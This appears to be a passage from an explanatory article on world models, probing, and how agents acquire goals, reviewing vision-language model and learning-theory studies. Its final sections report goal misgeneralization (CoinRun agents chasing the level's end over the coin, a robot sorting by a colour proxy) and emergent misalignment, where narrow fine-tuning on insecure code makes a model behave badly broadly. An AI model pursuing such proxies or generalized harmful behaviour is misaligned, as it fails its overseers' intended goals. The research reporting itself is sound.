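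An auxiliary loss also can't add a variable that the model's inputs do not determine. In one of Hara and Suzuki's tasks, an arm's recorded joint angles did not reset after a full turn, so the same pose could have two labels 360 degrees apart. No image could show which label was right. The trained readout's typical error stayed at ten times the tolerance, and success did not improve. Training a camera-only model to predict the weight of identical-looking sealed cartons would fail for the same reason, however many weighed examples it was given.

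### Replacing or adding an encoder

The sealed cartons need a force sensor, so engineers would have to add an encoder for its readings and retrain the predictor to use them. A different image encoder can also help when the current one blurs a visible detail.

Early vision-language models, which are language models that receive pictures through an image encoder, show both the benefit and the drawback. Many used CLIP, an encoder that learns by matching pictures with captions. A caption can fit a picture without mentioning which way a dog is facing. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong and colleagues (2024) looked for pairs of pictures that CLIP encoded almost identically but that DINOv2, an encoder trained on images alone, encoded very differently. They wrote 300 simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. People answered 95.7% correctly. The models got credit for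 a pair only if they answered both of its questions correctly, and most scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

Tong and colleagues sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, counting and viewpoint. Larger CLIP models trained on more data improved on only two of them, colour and the state of an object. This fits the training objective, because more captions do little to preserve details that captions rarely include.

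They then blended DINOv2's features with those of the original encoder in an open vision-language model. Raising DINOv2's share to about 75% made the model better at visual details. But the model also became worse at following instructions as the share rose, with a sharp drop at 87.5%. Passing both encoders' features to the language model side by side improved its vision without this loss. So adding the new encoder's features while keeping the old one's intact is safer than averaging the two.

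Replacing a planner's encoder means training the predictor from scratch on the new latent space and refitting every objective that uses the old states. Borrowing a large encoder avoids training one but makes each round of planning slower. A large encoder may also still fall short of the task's requirements, as in Hara and Suzuki's tests, where none of the three borrowed encoders met the 2 cm requirement.

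### Details that vision-language models hold but do not use

Replacing the encoder is unnecessary if its output already contains the missing detail. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) reported that linear readouts of the encoders in two models were at least 99.47% accurate on two simple visual tasks, although the full models failed at such tasks. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in tasks such as judging depth and matching points between pictures. Readouts of the encoders did well, while the full models often did little better than chance.

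Fu and colleagues tested three explanations. The visual information did not fade as it passed through the model, since readouts from later layers still worked. Better prompts helped only a little. Further training of the language model helped most, more than training the encoder or the connection between the two. These models therefore had much the same problem as Singh's planner, except that it lay in the language model rather than the objective.

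The language model can also supply some of what a weak encoder lacks, according to *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), which blocked parts of the processing in the encoder, the language model or both. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show which part an engineer should change.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, trace much of the failure to the models' tendency to turn pictures into words. In one test, a model is shown a shape and has to find it among four shapes in a second picture. Qwen3VL-2B, a small open model, got 97% right with familiar shapes such as stars when it could reason in words first. With random squiggles that have no name, it got 29% right when answering directly, where guessing would get 25%. Yet a direct comparison of its internal representations picked the right squiggle 74% of the time.

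Teaching the model made-up names for the squiggles raised its score to between 63% and 86%, depending on the kind of name. Training it directly on 1,000 pairs of pictures worked better, raising its score on new squiggles to 99%. It did about as well on simple mazes, which it had never seen in training, and improved by 16 points at matching faces. This helped related tasks, whereas training for hand position had hurt the robot's handling of cubes. The difference is probably because training on pairs taught the model a general way of comparing pictures, while the auxiliary loss favoured one variable.

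Some methods need no training. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) uses a model's attention to find the parts of a picture that are relevant to the question, and masks other parts before the model answers. This improved accuracy in four families of open models.

The problem persists. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) examined cases in which altering a picture hardly ever changed the answers of six vision-language models. Readouts of their encoders still distinguished the altered pictures from the originals 72% to 79% of the time. According to *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026), the encoders in several models represent the slant of a textured surface well, but the models make errors when describing it in words.

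Stronger models still make visual mistakes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified the failures of 24 models and attributed 66% of those on still images to misreading something visible. Confusion about orientation was one of the two most common errors. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 questions, and eight models all failed the same 16% of them on every attempt. For questions that involved counting, the share was 62%. Those figures were calculated before the benchmark added OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which ranks first outright in 11 of its 21 abilities. Both benchmarks score only answers, so they don't show whether the encoders lost the details or the language models failed to use them.

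### Measuring the cost

The final accuracy of a readout reveals little about how hard the variable was to extract. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure both by asking how briefly someone could transmit the labels. The sender has the latent states and their labels, and the receiver has only the states. In one version, the sender transmits the first few labels without any compression. Both sides train the same readout on them and use its predictions to compress the next batch, then retrain and continue. If each label has K possible values and the first batch contains t₁ labels, the total is

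codelength = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next batch of labels)

where p is the probability that the latest readout gives to the correct labels. A right answer that the readout expects costs almost nothing to send, and a surprising one costs a lot.

Suppose engineers want the warehouse robot's model to represent whether a crate faces outwards. They label 1,000 images and compare two encoders. The percentages below are the probabilities each readout assigns to the correct label.

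| Labels | Encoder A | Bits | Encoder B | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 50% | 10 | 50% | 10 |
| Next 90 | 80% | 29 | 50% | 90 |
| Next 400 | 99% | 6 | 80% | 129 |
| Last 500 | 99% | 7 | 99% | 7 |
| Total | | 52 | | 236 |

Both readouts end up equally accurate, so final accuracy does not distinguish the encoders. The codelength shows that the variable is much easier to extract from encoder A.

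The comparison can depend on how many labels the engineers have. An encoder that lets a readout learn a rough answer quickly may look better with 100 labels and worse with 10,000. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, therefore fix the quality of the readout and measure what is needed to reach it, such as the number of labels. This suits goals better, since a goal usually comes with a tolerance. For the robot's hand, an engineer would measure how many labelled images are needed to bring the error down to 2 cm.

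In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) adapt the codelength to the training of a whole model. They subtract the bits needed to send the same number of new labels with the finished model, and the remainder is the useful information that training added. At 99% confidence, 1,000 new labels would take about 15 bits, so encoder A's readout absorbed about 37 bits and encoder B's about 222. Donoway and colleagues want to distinguish training that brings out an ability the model already has from training that teaches a new one. The two cases can look identical before training. Qwen3VL-2B's 29% on squiggles suggested that it could not tell the squiggles apart, yet the answers for 1,000 training pairs, at 2 bits each, contain only 2,000 bits.

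The amounts of labelled data in these experiments differ enormously.

| Experiment | Labels | What training adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Singh, decoded position | 350 positions | A linear readout |
| Shahgir and colleagues, matching shapes | 1,000 pairs of pictures | A vision-language model with about 2 billion parameters |
| Hara and Suzuki, stacking | Positions in 2.2 million images | An encoder and predictor with 16 million parameters |

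Hara and Suzuki did not have to collect labels, because their simulator had recorded every position. On a real robot, the hand's position can be worked out from the joints, but finding the cubes would take motion-capture cameras or a separate detector. Hara and Suzuki had to retrain the whole model, which took about as much computation as the original training. Cheung and He's results suggest that a trained model may need much less. Nearly all the improvement in planning from their five additional epochs came in the first, though this was ordinary training without a new variable.

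Codelength also gives an early warning when labels can't be learned from the observations. If engineers label images by whether the left half of the room holds an even number of air molecules, each label will take about 1 bit to encode, however many they have already sent. The same is true of labels for blessed boxes if a blessing leaves no trace in the robot's observations. In Donoway and colleagues' terms, training on such labels adds almost no useful information, and neither an auxiliary loss nor a better encoder can change that. A goal about blessings then has to get its content from another source, such as a rule stated in words.

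If the codelength of the labels does not fall, engineers should try a larger readout and another sensor before giving up on the goal. The readout may be too simple to find a variable that the state contains in a complicated form, or the sensors may not supply the information needed. For example, labels for sealed cartons take 1 bit each when the model has only a camera, but much less once it receives force readings from a trial lift.

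## Goals given as definitions and goals instilled by reward

If an agent understands language and can write code, someone can give it a goal about a variable its world model lacks by defining the variable, which the agent can then compute when necessary. Otherwise, trainers can reward the agent, or show it labelled examples, until it behaves as they want. A variable that takes one line to define can be practically impossible to learn from rewards. Rewards can also teach an agent to pursue a variable that its trainers never intended.

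### Building a variable when it is needed

The warehouse robot could take on a goal about grue crates because its model already tracked colours and inspections. An agent that writes code can also invent new kinds of object, with rules for how they behave. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) describes a system that does this in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that come without instructions. The system builds an explicit model of the types of object it observes in a game and the rules that govern them. Across 25 games it built 170 types and 283 rules, with medians of 6 types and 10 rules per game. It cleared every level in 7,448 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline.

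If a type of object exists in only one game, no model has to contain it before the system plays that game. Once the system has written the type down as code, it can use the type in planning. As with the earthquake routine, though, the code needs the right inputs and has to run for every plan the agent considers.

### A file with a rare hash

SHA-256 is a standard function for computing a 256-bit hash of any file. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows how to predict which ones without running the function. Suppose somebody asks an agent for a file whose hash begins with 20 zero bits. The programming language Python can print a hash in digits of four bits each, so the whole goal is

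`sha256(file).hexdigest().startswith("00000")`

As with the hash of an array of atoms, definition and estimation are easy, and nearly all the difficulty is in steering. The definition takes one line, and a computer can check a small file in a few millionths of a second. Each new file has a 1 in 1,048,576 (2²⁰) chance of meeting the goal, so the agent will need about a million tries on average. It can add a number to the end of a file, check the hash, and move on to the next number. The chance that it will still have found nothing is 37% after 1,048,576 tries and 5% after three times as many.

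A learned world model would not shorten the search. Varying the best candidates does not help, because any change to a file produces a completely new hash. A file whose hash starts with 19 zeros is therefore no closer to success than any other.

Requiring more zeros makes steering harder without affecting the difficulty of the other two tasks. The times below are for a computer that can test 10 million files a second.

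| Zero bits required | Average number of tries | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 0.1 seconds |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 31 hours |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3,700 years |

Someone the aliens paid for such files would have to do the same search. The agent can also edit the line of code to switch to a different goal, such as a hash that begins with 20 ones.

Now suppose a trainer rewards the agent for each suitable file but never explains the rule. The agent will typically produce about a million files before its first reward, and that reward will not indicate which file will earn the next one. More training of this kind would not help. A resourceful agent could still work out the rule if it thought to hash the rewarded file and saw that the hash started with 20 zeros, which would happen by chance only once in a million files.

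### How well language models apply unfamiliar rules

A definition is useful only if the agent keeps to it. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models do this by giving 11 of them short programs and formal rules for what each symbol meant. The models had to work out the final values of each program's variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + meant subtraction, and another replaced the usual symbols with characters from a rarely used ancient script.

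With one set of formal rules, the open model QwQ 32B got 98% of the programs right when the symbols had their normal meanings, 86% when the symbols were new, and 7% when the meanings were swapped. The model could evidently follow stated rules, but it still used the usual meaning of + when the rules had changed it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly made this mistake, scoring 99%, 100% and 98% in the same three conditions, but its scores were 69%, 47% and 39% on much longer programs.

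New symbols can be harder for language models than old symbols with new meanings. In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked open models whether a program would run or break one of the supplied rules. On short programs written by people, the median loss of accuracy was 19 points with swapped meanings and 32 with new symbols, but two of the three strongest models lost more from the swap. One explanation is that weaker models need familiar notation to follow a program at all, while stronger ones can do without it but have trouble ignoring the symbols' usual meanings.

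Redefining ordinary words causes similar trouble. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told a model with 14 billion parameters to interpret one word as another, for example "letter" as "mouse". They then had it complete a sentence such as "The cat chased the tiny gray". Across 870 pairs of words, the instruction raised the average probability of the substitute ("letter") from 0% to 59% and cut that of the natural word ("mouse") from 18% to 2%. But when a single sentence using "mouse" in the ordinary way came between the instruction and the incomplete sentence, "mouse" again became the more likely completion.

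This suggests a risk for goals that give a common word an unusual meaning. If the warehouse owner defines a "clean" crate as one with no barcode, a language model may return to the ordinary meaning after reading a few pages about dirt. Replacing "clean" with an invented name might help. Defining the property in code would help more, because a function gives the same answer whatever text surrounds it, though the model could still fail to run it.

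Newer models do very well when they are told the rules of a small, self-contained world. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with invented rules and hidden objectives. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 18 of them when it had to discover both, and 69 when it received a short description of the rules and the winning condition, with no advice on strategy.

*Witness* (Ning, Liu et al., 2026) ran a similar test with puzzles in which the player draws a path through a grid. Its score, capped at 100, compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people take. Knowing the rules raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 59.9 to 97.8, although it could not run code. A 27-billion-parameter model improved only from 8.0 to 10.1. So the larger model mainly had trouble finding the rules, while the smaller one could barely use them even when it had them.

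Models are also getting better at finding strange rules. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) designed 20 games for *Learn2Play Bench*. In one, a worker wins promotion by stealing a colleague's lunch, and hard work achieves nothing. The models had to learn such rules from feedback over several attempts. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average score of 61 and an average best score of 80, compared with 54 and 84 for the top human player.

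The same games show how an agent can go wrong when it writes its own definitions. After one failed attempt at combining ingredients, an agent wrote a rule against many other combinations, including one that would have worked. With one of the models, an agent that reread its full records did better than agents that summarised them as rules or lessons. Another agent learned the relevant variable, which rooms at an inn were safe for which guests, but assigned the rooms so carelessly that a later guest had nowhere safe to stay.

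### Learning a parity from examples

Suppose every crate in the warehouse has 100 yes-or-no markings, and the owner wants only crates on which an even number of six particular markings are "yes". This is a parity, like whether the number of molecules in half a room is even, but the robot can see every marking and none of them changes. Naming the six markings defines the goal. There are about 1.2 billion ways to choose six from 100, so specifying the six takes about 30 bits.

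In principle, the robot could also learn the rule from very few examples. Each labelled crate eliminates about half of the remaining wrong rules, so 40 correct labels would almost certainly leave only the right one. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) gives the general requirement for k markings out of n as on the order of k log n examples. But checking 1.2 billion rules one by one takes a lot of computation, and neural networks aren't trained that way.

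Learning theorists model many practical methods as statistical query learners. Such a learner can only ask for the average of some quantity over all crates, such as how often marking 17 agrees with the label, and the answer may be slightly wrong. It tolerates noise because a few bad labels barely change an average. According to *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023), noisy versions of gradient descent, the standard way to train networks, fit this description.

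These learners fail on parity because a nearly correct guess does no better than a hopeless one. If all markings are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no", a rule that uses only five of the six is right exactly half the time because, as with the molecules, one unknown makes both answers equally likely. Any other wrong choice of markings is also right half the time, so the robot cannot tell when it is getting closer.

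We can put a number on this by scoring an even count as 1 and an odd count as −1. For any two different sets of markings, the product of their scores then averages zero, so the parities behave like perpendicular directions in space. A quantity that stays between −1 and 1 can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² of them. If each answer may be off by τ, a query may therefore rule out no more than 1/τ² candidates, and a learner needs roughly

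number of queries ≥ τ² × (number of possible sets)

With answers accurate to 0.01, each query may rule out only 10,000 of the 1.2 billion sets, so the robot could need about 120,000 queries. Estimating each average that accurately takes about 10,000 examples. If the robot uses fresh examples for each of the 120,000 queries, it needs about 1.2 billion examples.

For a fixed k, the number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ. Doubling the number of markings to 200 makes the search about 69 times longer but adds only about 6 bits to the definition. Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) show in *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* that a form of gradient descent can match the theoretical limit, but it still needs on the order of nᵏ⁻¹ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, which becomes impractical as k grows.

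The difficulty depends on how the agent learns. If all the labels are correct, each one gives an equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a short program can find the six markings almost at once by solving a little over 100 of these equations. An agent that suspects a parity could write that program itself. This method would fail if a few labels were wrong, and *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* notes that researchers believe noisy parities are hard for every method. The owner could avoid this difficulty by naming the six markings.

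### How people learn from arbitrary goals

People can adopt a new goal from a single instruction, but learning from it takes extra effort. *Reward Function Compression Facilitates Goal-Dependent Reinforcement Learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025) reports six experiments that measured this effort. Participants saw six pictures repeatedly and had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each. In some blocks of trials, a correct answer earned "+1". In others, a correct answer produced an abstract image that had been labelled "Goal" just before the trial, and a wrong answer produced one that had been labelled "Nongoal".

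| Experiment | Participants | What varied | Share of correct keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | One to four pairs of images per block | Fell as the number of pairs rose |
| 2 | 51 | Whether one feature identified the goal images | 71% if it did, 61% if not (second block of each kind) |
| 3 | 90 | New images on every trial, or points | 67% with images, 80% with points |
| 4 | 93 | The same two images throughout, or points | 77% with images, 80% with points |
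| 5 | 51 | Share of trials that reused a pair of images (75%, 50% or 25%) | 66%, 61% and 64% |
| 6 | 51 | Whether images kept the same label | 62% if they did, 55% if not |

Participants in the third experiment rarely failed to recognise the goal. They had to press a separate key to collect each good outcome, and 95% of these responses were correct. They still learned the picture keys more slowly than they did with points. In the fourth experiment, the gap had almost closed by the end of each block (92% against 93%).

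Molinaro and Collins explain this with what they call a compressed reward function. At first, people hold the goal images in working memory, which leaves less capacity for learning the keys. If the goals have something simple in common, such as all being purple, people can store that rule in long-term memory and apply it automatically. The fifth experiment showed that seeing the same images more often does not help by itself.

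The second experiment tested this account most directly. The images were simple figures that varied in shape, colour and fill. One feature separated goals from nongoals in the easy blocks, while participants had to consider all three in the hard blocks. Molinaro and Collins took the hard rule from a 1961 classification, which defines it as the parity of three features. The example in their paper is slightly easier than the parity rule, because three of its four goal images are circles. People evidently benefit from a short rule even when they have only four goal images to remember.

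Reaction times also support the account. Participants tended to learn better in whichever condition they collected rewards faster. But this is a correlation, and nobody observed the compressed rule itself. Molinaro and Collins say it is still unknown how people derive such a rule from examples.

Some writers on AI alignment expect something similar in artificial minds. They argue that more intelligent systems compress their representations, and that goals will become simpler too because they are partly built from the same representations as beliefs. Critics reply that intelligent agents also represent more things. A dog's goals are more complex than those of a single-celled organism, and a mathematician can want to prove a theorem that most people couldn't state. The experiments don't settle this dispute, because they show people finding a short rule for goals that already had one, not giving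 up a complex goal for a simpler one.

### When training strengthens a different variable

A compressed rule can fail outside the examples that produced it. If every goal image so far has been purple, the rule "purple" identifies them all correctly, but it will misclassify a purple image that isn't a goal. An agent that learns only from rewards can make the same mistake, especially if its model lacks the variable its trainers have in mind.

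For example, the warehouse owner rewards the robot for putting fragile crates on the bottom shelf and the others higher up. The robot's model represents colour and size but not fragility. Suppose 50 of the 100 training crates are fragile, and 45 of the fragile crates and 5 of the sturdy ones are red. Putting the red crates on the bottom shelf and the rest higher up then earns the reward for 90 crates. If sorting by size would earn it for only 70, training will strengthen the connection between colour and shelf.

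Colour has become a proxy, a represented variable that the agent pursues in place of the intended one. Training on the other ten crates pushes the network somewhat towards representing fragility, but it can't do so if fragility has no effect on the camera image. The owner may be satisfied with 90% until a new supplier sends glassware in blue crates and the robot puts it on the top shelf. A proxy has to fit the reward at least partly. When the goal depends on the parity of six markings, no such proxy is available, because no single marking or smaller group of markings predicts the label. A robot trained on that goal would probably learn nothing useful.

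An agent can also learn to pursue a proxy when the intended variable is easy to see. The best-known case is CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents whose only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so collecting the coin and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin, agents often ran past it to the end.

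This failure can go unnoticed when an agent gets the coin by accident. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels collected the moved coin 59% of the time, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference could have come from avoiding monsters and lava better. When the trained agent missed the coin, it kept going right. A different training method did produce an agent that sought the coin. That agent kept learning on the new levels, without receiving rewards there.

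*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that slightly more varied training also fixes the problem. When the coin appeared at random positions in the last 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere. The original failure therefore shows which of two variables training led the agent to pursue when both earned the same reward, not that the agent's network had no variable for the coin.

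### Narrow lessons and broad misalignment

Language models can also learn something broader than their trainers intended. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, may start behaving badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The examples fit the narrow rule "write insecure code" and the broader rule "behave badly" equally well.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with very small changes to a model of 14 billion parameters. They left the original weights alone and trained rank-1 adapters on just nine layers. A rank-1 adapter changes a layer's weight matrix W by the product of two vectors:

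W′ = W + baᵀ

The adapter can only add a multiple of one fixed direction, b, to the layer's output. The vector a determines that multiple for each input. Since a few such changes can affect behaviour widely, the model probably already had a general representation of harmful behaviour, which fine-tuning only had to amplify.

Training could favor the general change because of its efficiency and stability. Efficiency is how much a weight change of a given size reduces the training loss, and stability is how little the loss rises when something disturbs the changed weights. A narrow change has to make the model behave badly in one area and avoid doing so elsewhere. If the training data contain only bad code, they don't reward the model for avoiding bad behavior elsewhere, so the narrow change may need larger or more delicate adjustments while fitting the data no better.

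*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* gives some evidence that narrow changes are hard to obtain. It compares 29 schedules for varying the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. None of them produced better behaviour in other areas with a similar or lower training loss. The comparison covers only one model and one kind of bad data, and it doesn't rule out other methods, such as mixing good examples from other areas into the training data.

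Studies disagree about how well mixing in good examples works. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* attributes much of the disagreement to the standard test for misalignment, whose results change substantially when its prompts are longer. Measured rates of misalignment should therefore be interpreted with caution.

As with CoinRun, broad misalignment doesn't imply that the model lacks the narrower variable. Language models can usually distinguish a programming question from a medical one, so they could learn to behave badly only in code, but training favours the general variable over the narrow one.

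An engineer whose robot sorts crates by colour faces the same uncertainty, and can resolve some of it by fitting a readout for fragility to the latent state. If the readout works, the robot mainly needs training examples that separate colour from fragility, such as fragile blue crates and sturdy red ones. If it fails, the model may first need an auxiliary loss or another sensor. The engineer could also give the robot a list of fragile products, provided the robot can read the labels on the crates.
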